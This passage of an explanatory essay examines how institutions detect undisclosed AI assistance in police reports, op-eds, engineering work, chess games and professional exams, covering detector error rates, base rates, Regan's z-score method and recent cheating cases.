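# Verifying that a decision or credential was produced without hidden AI assistance

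## What is being verified, and how checks go wrong

People rely on exam results, peer reviews, court rulings and professional sign-offs largely because a particular person did the thinking behind them. Language models, which are AI systems that generate text, can now do much of that thinking. Hidden AI assistance is the undisclosed use of an AI system when the rules forbid that use or require the person to disclose it. Schools, publishers, courts and regulators check for it with methods ranging from supervised exam rooms to software that analyzes a text's wording. These checks establish different things, and all of them sometimes give wrong results.

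An American police officer's signature on a report may not show how much of it the officer wrote or checked. Axon, which dominates the market for police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft reports from the camera's audio. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, sign an acknowledgement of having reviewed it, and paste the text into the department's records. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reviewed public records and Axon's manuals and found that it is often impossible to tell afterwards which parts of a report came from the software. A report that an officer rewrote almost entirely can look the same as one where the officer only fixed two names, or scrolled to the bottom and signed.

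Errors in the text sometimes reveal that software wrote it. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts a case in Heber City, Utah, where the program picked up a film playing in the background and reported that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant said this was how the department learned to correct its AI drafts. Anyone would catch that error, but a tired reader can easily miss a wrong number plate. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, who tested a simpler Axon product, complained that it got names and plates wrong.

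### Five claims that people run together

Someone who relies on a signed report may have any of these claims in mind:

1. A real human is involved.
2. The human is who they say they are.
3. Nobody used AI.
4. The human wrote the text.
5. The human made the judgment.

Proof of one claim does not prove the next. For example, in *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a digital credential that lets people show a website that they are human without revealing anything else. It is a form of proof of personhood, a method of showing that an account belongs to a real human who holds only one such account. By design, the credential does not confirm a legal name. It also cannot confirm who is typing. Adler and colleagues accept that a holder might give an AI agent access to a verified dating profile and have it run a scam.

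Knowing a person's identity does not rule out AI assistance. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. His identity was never in question, but he soon confirmed that he had used AI to write the piece (Welch, 2026, *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*).

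The absence of AI does not show that the named person wrote the text, since a ghostwriter or colleague may have helped. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), concerns an "Engineer A" who lacked confidence in technical writing and relied on a mentor to help refine report drafts. Engineer A turned to AI only when the mentor retired. Even a perfect test for AI would not have detected the mentor's help with the earlier reports.

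A person can put a language model's argument into their own words, or have a model write up an argument of their own, so knowing who wrote a text doesn't establish whose argument it is. Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, defended Druckenmiller's op-ed as the second case. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, quotes him as asking whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and adding that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. But people can sincerely hold an opinion whose supporting argument came from a machine. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, point out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. Their software, which tries to identify where a text's ideas came from, gave a 98.3% probability that the op-ed's ideas came from AI, though they caution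 that a model's prediction is not direct evidence of how a text was written.

The claim to verify depends on the rule being enforced. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoupling Content and Expression* that academic conferences usually accept papers that a language model has polished and reject papers that it has fabricated, while writing teachers tend to want no AI use at all. A check that flags any AI use would suit those teachers but would wrongly flag conference papers that a model had only polished.

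### Where evidence can come from

The most obvious way to check for AI assistance is to examine the finished work, either by reading it attentively or by using text detectors, which are programs that judge from the text alone whether AI wrote it. Style is evidence of who chose the words, but errors are better evidence of whether anyone checked them. Engineer A's client correctly noticed that the report read as if two people had written it, but Engineer A had checked that report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles. A set of AI-drafted design plans had received only a cursory look, which showed in their misaligned dimensions and missing safety features.

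The AI provider may hold better evidence. It can keep logs, or it can watermark its output with a statistical signal that makes the output recognisable later. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-drafted reports, the department struggled to find them, but Axon, the provider, had been tracking them internally and exported the data, according to EFF. However, a provider can only help with its own products. Many models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Adler and colleagues note that users can delete the watermarking function from the code of some of these models.

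An institution can also control the setting where people work. Rajendhran and colleagues needed stories they could be sure humans had written, so they had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members write in person rather than hiring writers online. Such supervision is strong evidence of human authorship, but only for work that people can finish in one place within a few hours.

Process evidence means drafts, notes, timestamps, typing records or logs that show how a piece of work was produced. California now requires some of it from the police. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires agencies to disclose AI use in a report, keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, and record who used the AI and which footage went into the report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for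 police use of generative AI report writing* describes it as the first such disclosure rule in any US state. Axon had defended saving only the final report, saying in a statement printed in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that police departments have long done so. EFF replies that a word processor records one author's thinking, whereas Axon's Draft One adds a second party's. That seems right, and a saved draft lets a court see what the officer changed. But if the officer changed nothing, the draft cannot show whether the officer read it and found it accurate or never read it.

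The remaining check is to question the person afterwards. Someone who made a judgment can usually say what they considered and why they rejected the alternatives. This check can fail because a person can study the software's reasons beforehand, and because honest people forget. Missing records weaken it further. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the written report could blame the software for the discrepancy, and nobody could check that claim without the draft.

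### Why advice leaves less behind than copied text

A page of copied AI text contains hundreds of word choices that a model made, and each is weak statistical evidence that the text is AI-generated. If a person takes only the idea from a model and writes the page themselves, the word choices are their own and don't provide this evidence.

Rajendhran and colleagues had a language model write 50 short stories of about 500 words, reduced each to an outline, and asked human writers who never saw the originals to write stories from the outlines. Pangram 4, a commercial text detector, flagged all 50 AI originals but only four of the 50 human retellings (8%), even though the retellings used the model's plots.

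Ideas do leave some trace. The researchers' detector, which works from an outline of each text instead of its wording, flagged 68% of the retellings. In the opposite experiment, where AI wrote all the prose, the detector's flag rate fell from about 95% when the model received only a topic to about 7% when it received a full human outline. Still, 50 stories is a small sample, and the writers of the retellings followed a complete plan, which gives a detector much more to find than if they had taken one suggestion out of ten.

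A bare decision may carry no trace of AI assistance. An approval or refusal is a choice between two options, and it looks the same whoever made it. Adler and colleagues describe a similar case on social media, where AI-run accounts repost only what humans wrote. The AI contributes only "unobservable decisions" about what to repost, so a detector has no AI text to examine.

### Error rates and base rates

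A check's false positive rate is the share of unaided human work it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-assisted work it misses. Designers trade one off against the other when they choose the threshold, the score above which work is flagged. Rajendhran and colleagues ran their detector over roughly 80,000 documents labelled as human and set the threshold so that 1% of them would be flagged. A higher threshold would wrongly flag less human work but miss more AI-assisted work.

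Both rates also depend on what counts as assistance. In the same researchers' tests on texts that were either wholly human or wholly AI, Pangram 4 flagged 97.3% of the AI texts and 0.3% of the human ones. It flagged 54.6% of human essays to which a language model had made only minor corrections. Those flags are false positives if the rule allows AI proofreading, but correct if it bans AI outright.

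The chance that a flag against an accused student is wrong depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all checked work that was AI-assisted. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a tool that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| | If 10% are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Human essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
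| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 99 |
| All flags | 990 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 52% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but when cheating is rare, there are so many more honest essays that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the AI-written ones. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *p* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate, the share of flags that are wrong is *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*]. A better tool helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. At Pangram 4's rates (97.3% detection and 0.3% false positives), if 1% of essays were AI-written, there would be about 97 correct flags and 30 wrong ones per 10,000 essays, so nearly a quarter of the accusations would be against honest students.

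Nobody knows the base rate of hidden AI use, but an institution can estimate it from the share of work flagged, *f*, using *b* = (*f* − *p*) / (1 − *m* − *p*). In the right-hand column, *f* is 1.89%, which gives the correct base rate of 1%. When cheating is rare, however, a small error in the tool's assumed false positive rate can cause a large relative error in the estimate. If the false positive rate for these students were actually 1.5%, the same 189 flags would mean that only about 0.4% of the essays were AI-written.

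A second check can remove most of the false positives if its errors are independent of the first one's. If such a tool had the same error rates and were run on the 189 flagged essays, about 81 AI essays and one human essay would remain flagged. Two text detectors that both misclassify the same plain prose style would help much less, which is a good reason to look for the second piece of evidence outside the text.

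When the evidence is a series of decisions rather than a text, investigators often summarise it with a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a result and what one would expect without AI help. (The standard deviation measures how much results normally scatter.) The formula is *z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation. Suppose unaided people pick the same option as a certain AI system half the time. Over 100 independent decisions, one would expect 50 matches with a standard deviation of 5, so a person with 65 matches has a z-score of 3. An unaided person would score that high about once in 740 tries, assuming results follow the usual bell curve. Over four decisions, even a perfect match gives a z-score of only 2 and happens by luck one time in 16.

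If 10,000 honest people are screened, more than a dozen will reach a z-score of 3 by chance. The odds of guilt at that score are therefore not simply 740 to 1, because they also depend on the base rate, as they do with essays. The score is also reliable only if the expected value is accurate. If this person's cases were unusually easy, so that anyone competent would have agreed with the machine, the 65 matches are very weak evidence.

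### What it means to be accountable

Because direct proof is so hard to get, institutions rely heavily on having someone answer for the result. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a decision or credential, this means a named person who can explain the decision, correct it and bear the consequences.

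The arrangement is attractive because nobody has to watch the thinking. People who expect to be questioned, and penalized for bad answers, have reason to think before they sign. Bovens observes that accountability serves prevention as well as later scrutiny. The arrangement also gives people harmed by the decision someone to complain to.

Rule-makers have mostly responded to AI by restating who is liable. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors holds the licence-holder completely responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance" and requires detailed records showing control of the work. Axon says that officers remain fully responsible for what their reports contain. Such rules stop signatories from shifting the blame to a program, and they are easy to apply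 because they require only the signatory's name.

For the same reason, a person can still be liable for a decision in which they exercised no judgment. NSPE requires an engineer to be in "responsible charge", which means taking part from conception to completion and making the engineering decisions personally or supervising those who do. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough. Engineer A did not meet that standard on the design plans but was still answerable for them. This was close to nominal review, in which a person signs off without examining the case. A nominal reviewer can be fined or lose a licence, but cannot explain a decision they never made and will struggle to correct it.

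The threat of consequences also works only when failures are discovered. Engineer A's client raised concerns because the dimensions did not line up and safety features were missing. If the software had got these right, the plans would have been acceptable after the same cursory review, and nobody would have had reason to ask who did the engineering.

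## Chess: inferring computer help from the moves

A chess game contains dozens of decisions, and for almost every one a program can work out afterwards which choice was best, whereas a single approval or refusal contains no evidence of a machine's advice. Chess engines, the programs that calculate and rank the available moves, have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and an ordinary phone can run one. Chess officials have therefore had longer than anyone else to develop statistics for detecting hidden help and rules for using those statistics.

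Investigators look at whether a player's moves agreed with an engine's more often than someone of that strength could manage alone. To measure this, the international chess federation (FIDE) currently accepts only the method of Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, according to its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024).

### From a rating to a z-score

Regan's model starts with the player's Elo rating, which rises with good results and falls with bad ones. The world's best players are rated around 2800. As Regan explains in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), he trained the model on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, grouping players by rating into bands at 25-point intervals from 1025 to 2825. The games show how people at each level choose moves, including how often they miss the best one.

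Regan derives three settings from the player's rating, which he calls sensitivity (strategic judgment), consistency (how well the player handles tactical complications) and "heave" (roughly the opposite of depth of thinking). An engine evaluates the legal moves in each position, and the model combines those values with the three settings to give every legal move a probability. A plainly forced capture might get 95%, while the engine's first choice in a quiet position with several decent plans might get 30%. Regan compares the result to a 1,000-sided die, with each move painted on a number of faces proportional to its probability. Rolling one such die for each position gives one plausible set of choices by an unaided player of that rating.

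The rest is arithmetic. If *pᵢ* is the probability that an unaided player picks the engine's first choice on move *i*, the expected number of matches is the sum of all the *pᵢ*. The z-score is then

*z* = (matches − Σ*pᵢ*) / √(Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

Chess moves aren't quite independent, since a player who has understood a position may find several good moves in a row. This formula treats them as independent, so Regan corrects the z-scores by lowering them 10–15%, which turns 4.5 into roughly 3.8 to 4.05.

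The final score combines three tests. The first checks whether the player's moves match the engine's first choice. The second also gives credit for moves that the engine values as highly as its first choice, because two moves are often equally good. The third measures how much worse the player's moves were, on average, than the best ones. The third test should help detect a cheat who sometimes plays the engine's second or third choice to look human.

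How often a player agrees with an engine depends heavily on the positions they face. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for tournament officials, Regan expects a player rated 1400 to match the first choice of the engine Stockfish 16 on 39% of moves, and a player rated 2800 to match it on 61%. If a fifth of all positions have a forced or obvious best move, the lower-rated player matches the engine in almost 25% of the other positions and the higher-rated player in slightly over 50%.

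Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 65 of 100 moves. Players at that level average about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the z-score appears to be 3. But suppose 30 of the positions were so clear-cut that the model gives the best move a 95% chance of being played, while in the other 70 the chance was 41%. The expected number of matches rises to about 57, the standard deviation falls to about 4.3, and the z-score drops to 1.8, which is unremarkable.

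An out-of-date rating can make an honest player look suspicious. During the pandemic, many young players kept improving while their official ratings stayed the same, and Regan describes estimating their true strength as his main scientific role in that period. By his figures, a player who is 300 rating points stronger matches the engine's choice about five more times per 100 moves. A teenager 300 points better than their rating would therefore score nearly two standard deviations above expectation over 400 moves without any help.

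### Screening and the full test

Regan uses two stages, a screening test and a full test, and only the full test supports a judgment about a player. The screening test compares everyone in a tournament with broad averages for their ratings, and it can produce results within an hour of the games finishing. It converts each player's result to the scale of 100 tosses of a fair coin, where 50 is expected and 5 is the standard deviation. Anything from 40 to 60 counts as normal. In his 2022 slides, Regan labels 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red. He avoids the z-scale at this stage to remind officials that screening only shows where to pay attention.

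Screening also helps officials answer weak complaints. An engine's preferred move changes as it calculates, and a suspicious opponent who replays the game at home may count a match if the move played appears on the screen at any moment. The opponent may also count only the stretch of the game where the moves matched best. Regan's software instead runs the engine for a fixed amount of analysis and by default covers every move from turn 9 to turn 60. When a low-rated player beats several much stronger ones, the screening report often shows that the opponents made more mistakes than usual. FIDE's regulations treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on someone playing better than their rating suggests.

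The full test uses the position-by-position probabilities and takes hours per game. According to Regan, it most often shows that the player faced unusually forcing positions, and it often brings players who screened above 65 back into the normal range. His 2023 screening gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s. Taken at face value, that is a z-score of 5, which should arise by chance about once in 3.5 million performances. However, the player had won only four points from nine games, which is low for someone using an engine.

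### Checking thousands of players

An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,600 performances, where a performance is a set of games such as one player's games in one tournament. On average, 50,000 honest performances would include 1.6 such scores, with about an 80% chance of at least one. Regan says that FIDE's prize-giving events produce close to 100,000 performances a year. At that rate, honest players would reach a z-score of 4 about three times a year and a z-score of 5 about once every 35 years.

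Looking at one tournament alone doesn't solve the problem. A score of 65 in an event with 40 players is less striking when many similar events took place the same weekend. The relevant number is how many players officials could have picked out, including those whose results attracted no attention. Regan calls this the look-elsewhere effect, a term from physics.

The base rate of cheating matters just as much. Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with one in 50 to one in 100 online. To approximate the odds that a player cheated, he divides the odds against the result occurring by chance by the number of players per cheater. The table uses the lower rate for each setting.

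| z-score | Frequency by chance | Odds of cheating, in person | Odds of cheating, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,600 | 3 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 to 1 | 900 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |

Sports tribunals must be "comfortably satisfied" of guilt, which Regan interprets as odds between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. FIDE's thresholds follow from this standard. When there is no other evidence, FIDE presumes cheating if a player's z-score is above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, and the player must then prove their innocence.

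These odds assume that every cheat reaches the threshold. Regan argues that the odds would stay the same if only a tenth did, because a less sensitive test would also be less likely to flag the rare brilliant but honest player. That seems wrong for a properly calibrated z-score, which by definition reaches 4 in one honest performance out of 31,600. If 2% of 30,000 online players cheat, there are 600 cheats, and about one honest player would reach a z-score of 4. If only 60 of the cheats reached that score, the odds would be about 60 to 1, below the range Regan regards as sufficient. How strongly a high score indicates cheating therefore depends partly on how much help cheats usually take.

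### Help on a few moves

Constant help is easy to detect. A player rated 2100 who copied the engine on all 100 moves would have 50 more matches than expected, or ten standard deviations. If the player consulted the engine on only three moves in every 100, they would have found half of those anyway on average, so the help would add 1.5 matches, or 0.3 standard deviations. The expected z-score grows with the square root of the number of moves, so at this rate it would reach 5 only after about 28,000 moves, or roughly 1,100 games.

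A skilled cheat would use the engine only in positions where they were about to make a mistake. All three moves would then be extra matches, worth 0.6 standard deviations, but reaching a z-score of 5 would still take nearly 280 games. The test based on the size of errors may do better here, since a wrong choice in a critical position is a large error, but honest players also avoid their usual blunders in some tournaments.

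Computer help with just three moves can decide a game. The help can be even slighter: an accomplice might signal only that a winning move exists, so that the player knows to look for it but finds it by their own calculation.

Regan has deliberately accepted that his model will miss some sparse cheating. Neural networks might find subtler patterns, but he considers them brittle and prefers a model whose results he can explain. A player facing a ban can at least examine the model's probabilities.

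Online platforms can strengthen the evidence from the moves with other data, such as move timing and whether the player keeps switching to another window. If the moves and the behaviour give independent z-scores, and both count equally, the combined score is their sum divided by √2. Two scores of 3.5 combine to 4.95, so two results that are inconclusive separately can be very strong evidence together.

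### When officials find a phone

In over-the-board chess, the best additional evidence is usually a device, such as a phone. When there is other evidence of cheating, FIDE's regulations allow a z-score of 2.50 or higher to support the case, although one in 161 honest performances reaches that level. Regan reasons that few honest players carry a phone during a game. If 500 did so each year, one of them would reach a z-score of 4 by chance only about once in 63 years.

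The same reasoning can badly mislead investigators who search for oddities after seeing the score. Regan gives the example of a high-scoring player who wears green sneakers. Few players wear them, but they have nothing to do with cheating, and nearly everyone has some rare feature. A heavy sweater in hot June weather is a harder case, because it could hide a device. Regan supposes that ten players a year dress that way. A z-score of 3.29 occurs by chance about one time in 2,000, so an innocent player would have both the sweater and the score once in 200 years. If officials looked for ten such behaviours, they would accuse an innocent player once every 20 years.

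In October 2024, at the Spanish Team Championship in Melilla, someone found a phone in a toilet with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. Arbiters locked the room and saw Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster ranked in the world's top 100, try the door, but he did not use another toilet that was unlocked. Two opponents had already complained about his frequent absences. Shevchenko admitted hiding the phone and using it during a game to open Lichess, a chess website, but denied using an engine.

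The statistics did not settle whether the grandmaster had cheated. In the first decision, FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*, the ethics panel noted that one engine gave a z-score above 2.5 while newer engines all gave lower scores. The panel concluded that he had attempted to cheat, banned him for three years with one year suspended, and let him keep his title. It added that the results "do not exonerate" him, which is fair because a few consultations in one game would hardly affect the score.

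Both sides appealed. FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating, pointed out that three of eight tests exceeded 2.5 when applied only to the game in which he admitted using the phone. It conceded that it could not single out one game and ignore the other tests, which is another instance of the many-comparisons problem. In the appeal decision, *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), the judges held that attempts count as cheating and that the confession was enough despite the lack of statistical evidence. They kept the ban and revoked his grandmaster title. TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*, counts him as the fourth player to lose that title.

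Statistics mattered even less in FIDE's ethics case 2/2026. After the fifth round of a 2025 festival in Ljubljana, arbiters found a phone in a young player's shoe with the position from the player's game open on Chess.com. The investigators asked Regan to analyse the games but left his report out of their conclusions. In FIDE's *Alleged Cheating at ‘Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025’* (2026), the panel said that further analysis of the report was not relevant and banned the player for two years. A normal z-score would not have helped the player, because the rules forbid attempted cheating whether or not it improves anyone's moves.

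### Public accusations

Hans Niemann's case shows how different the evidence can be between online games and games played in person. In September 2022 Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day and later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had publicly admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16.

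In October 2022 Chess.com, the largest online platform, published a 72-page report alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money. Chess.com did not claim to have proof that he had cheated in person. Regan analysed Niemann's in-person games and found no evidence of cheating, and FIDE's investigators reached the same conclusion. The investigators also concluded that he had cheated online more often than he admitted, though less often than Chess.com alleged. In December 2023 FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

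Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, went much further. From 2023 he published statistics about named players' online results on social media, with labels such as "Cheating Tuesdays", a play on Chess.com's weekly Titled Tuesday tournament. FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026) describes the findings of experts consulted by the Fair Play Commission. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found that their winning streaks fitted normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, two of Kramnik's targets. Kramnik objected that he looked for "overperforming" streaks rather than winning streaks, and that the experts had misrepresented his method.

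On 3 July 2026 a panel of three banned Kramnik for two years over his public conduct, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. All three members found him guilty of bullying, and a majority found that he had made reckless accusations of cheating. In the majority's view, even an analysis good enough to justify a private inquiry would not have justified naming people in public. The panel did not decide whether his method works. He had not fully disclosed it and had declined to answer the investigators' questions, so the experts could assess only fragments of it.

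The panel's chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on several charges, including reckless accusation. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that the experts' fragmentary review could not refute Kramnik's model. He has a point about research, because researchers need to be able to publish methods that FIDE has not approved. But Kramnik published the names without the method, when he could have published the method alone. The panel noted that none of the people responsible for the other detection systems publish results for named individuals.

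A public list of unusual scores would consist mostly of honest people. Among 100,000 in-person performances a year, about 135 honest ones would reach a z-score of 3. If one player in 5,000 cheated, there would be only 20 cheats, so even if the test caught all of them, 87% of the people on the list would be innocent.

People on such lists can suffer badly. The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had caused him panic attacks, sleep problems and suicidal thoughts, and that his rapid rating fell by 68 points. Kramnik denies having accused him. Naroditsky, who also denied cheating, died in October 2025, aged 29. Brown (2026), in *Chess federation suspends former world champion*, reports that the cause was an abnormal heartbeat after an accidental overdose, and the Fair Play Commission explicitly avoided linking the death to the accusations. In his last livestream,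 Naroditsky said that when he started doing well, "people assume the worst of intentions". An accused player cannot clear their name by playing, because every good result looks like further evidence of cheating. Алешин (2026), in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*, reports that Kramnik appealed a week after the ruling.

FIDE's rules are meant to keep suspicions of cheating private. A player may report a suspicion confidentially to an arbiter during a competition, but making an allegation without reasonable grounds is an offence, even in private. Investigations stay confidential until the Fair Play Commission finishes them.

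### Programming contests

Contestants in online programming contests face the same temptation to use computer help, but organisers have far less to measure. Many different programs can pass the tests set for a problem. No engine ranks each line of code against the alternatives, so nobody can calculate how often an unaided contestant should agree with the best choice. Organisers can compare a contestant's results with their rating, but a contest may have only half a dozen problems, while Regan prefers a hundred moves for screening in chess.

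In September 2024 Codeforces, one of the largest organisers of programming contests, barred contestants from giving problem statements to AI systems or using AI to write the main logic of a solution. It still allowed AI translation of the statements and minor code completion. Codeforces looks for violations partly by comparing submissions after a contest, and it can disqualify contestants whose code is suspiciously similar. This can catch two people who paste in the same model's answer, but it will not catch someone who asks a model for the key idea and then writes the program themselves.

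## Professional exams: the return to test centres

Professional exam bodies rely mainly on controlling the conditions in which candidates work, because it is hard to tell from a high score where the answers came from. A chess player who keeps finding an engine's moves looks suspicious because unaided people can't play like that, but a well-prepared exam candidate is supposed to give the right answers.

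During the Covid pandemic, many of these bodies let candidates sit exams at home while a supervisor watched through a webcam. Two large ones reversed that policy in 2026. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British-based body with students worldwide, ended most remote exams in March. In August, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) began requiring candidates to sit the LSAT, the main admission test for American law schools, at test centres.

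### ACCA's reasons

In ACCA's June 2026 session, 119,662 students completed 136,544 exams (Umesh, 2026, *ACCA publishes June 2026 exam pass rates*). Under the new policy, set out in ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, students can sit an exam remotely only in countries where ACCA has no exam centre, and it has centres in more than 90 countries. One qualification, a diploma in sustainability, stays remote everywhere. A student who books a remote exam in one country and takes it in another loses the result, which stops people from choosing a country just to avoid the exam hall.

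In its FAQs, ACCA attributes the change to concerns about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves", but doesn't mention AI. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, did so in an interview with the *Financial Times*, quoted in City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. She said that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than the safeguards against them, and that technology led by AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

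Neither explanation gives the number of remote candidates who cheated, with or without AI. The most specific public evidence is an anecdote. According to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*, a student told the *Financial Times* about a friend who had fed exam questions to a chatbot.

Accountants also cheated in exams before chatbots were common. In 2022 the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $100 million to settle US charges that its auditors had cheated on exams and that the firm had misled investigators. Much cheating of this kind relies on colleagues sharing answers. A chatbot removes the need for a colleague and can answer questions nobody has seen before, so it is reasonable to expect more cheating, even if ACCA has not shown how much.

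Other accountancy bodies considered the same risk and kept some remote exams. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still allowed some when ACCA announced its change. The Association of Taxation Technicians explicitly banned AI tools in its online exams and required webcam monitoring, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). A ban on AI makes it easier to punish a candidate who is caught, but it does not help a supervisor detect its use.

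### The LSAT and organised cheating

In August 2025, LSAC announced that it would suspend online LSAT testing in mainland China after that October's exam. Susan Krinsky, LSAC's executive vice president for operations, blamed "organized efforts by individuals and companies" that claimed to offer cheating services for virtually every standardised test (*Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*). Her explanation differs from the account people often give, in which AI drove the LSAT, like ACCA's exams, back into test centres.

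Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, describes businesses that charged $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. They hired people to take the test and memorise the questions, then sold the compiled questions to later candidates. This method doesn't require AI. LSAC's announcements don't mention AI or give the share of cheating that the organised businesses account for. The LSAT is therefore good evidence that remote exams are hard to secure, but weak evidence about the role of AI.

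LSAC extended the change to nearly all candidates in February 2026. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky gave two reasons besides deterring misconduct. Most of the candidates whose problems stop them from finishing are testing remotely. Remote candidates are also only about 40% of all candidates but account for most score holds, in which LSAC delays a result while it investigates a possible irregularity.

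Those figures imply that a remote candidate was at least one and a half times as likely as an in-person candidate to have a score held. Suppose that 1,000 people take the test and LSAC holds 20 scores. If remote candidates account for just over half of the holds, that is at least 10 holds among 400 remote candidates, or 2.5%, against at most 10 among 600 in-person candidates, or 1.7%. A hold is only a suspicion, and supervising someone at home may produce more false alarms, so remote candidates did not necessarily cheat one and a half times as often.

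Test centres will not stop the trade in questions. The businesses in the Reuters investigation photographed in-person exams as well as online ones, and a candidate who has memorised stolen questions brings nothing into the room for a supervisor to find. Krinsky accepts that in-centre testing "is not a panacea".

### What a remote supervisor can see

A remote supervisor sees and hears what the candidate's own equipment transmits, which is enough to compare a face with an identity document, notice a second voice, and see that the candidate has left their chair. Software on the exam computer can also report which other programs are running. Remote supervisors can therefore establish fairly well who is taking the exam and whether they are using that computer for anything else.

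Remote supervision is much worse than a test centre at establishing that the candidate has no help, because the supervisor can't see beyond the camera's view or detect a separate device that never connects to the exam computer. A check of the room at the start shows only what was there at that moment. The candidate also chooses and prepares the room, whereas in a test centre the exam body does that and can store everyone's belongings outside.

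Much of what a remote supervisor sees is ambiguous. People look away from the screen when they think, and home internet connections fail. An invigilator in a test centre can walk over to check. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, 26,559 people took the LSAT in August 2025, 39% of them remotely. If monitoring had wrongly raised suspicions about 1% of those roughly 10,400 remote candidates, about 100 honest people would have had their scores delayed.

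Chess gives a rough idea of how much requiring people to attend in person deters cheating. Regan estimates that cheating is about a hundred times more common online than in person. Exam candidates have more at stake than most online chess players and are supervised more closely at home, so the ratio may not hold for exams, but cheating is probably still more common in exams taken at home.

### Unsupervised exams

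When an exam is unsupervised, the exam body depends on markers to notice AI-written answers. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested how well this works. They created 33 fictitious students, used GPT-4 to write their answers to take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules, and submitted the answers through the university's normal system. The markers did not know about the experiment.

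The markers raised no concerns about 31 of the 33 AI submissions (94%). On average, the AI answers scored half a classification boundary higher than real students' answers, where a boundary is the step from, say, a lower second to an upper second. Real students did better only in the final-year module. With only 33 submissions, the true rate at which markers raise concerns could plausibly be as high as 20%, but most of the cheating would still go unnoticed at that rate.

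The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models are unlikely to share its weakness in final-year work, since by the time of ACCA's decision they could pass the demanding exams for chartered financial analysts.

One of the closest recent equivalents is a 2025 test at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Meng Zili and Zhang Jun, who teach engineering there, used commercial AI glasses to answer an undergraduate electrical engineering exam. The answers scored 92.5%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). The class average was 72, and the score would have placed the glasses in the top five of more than 100 students. Unlike the Reading study, the test did not measure whether markers could spot AI answers. It shows that an AI system can now do extremely well on a technical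 exam of the kind that universities hold in supervised halls.

### Who pays for the test centre

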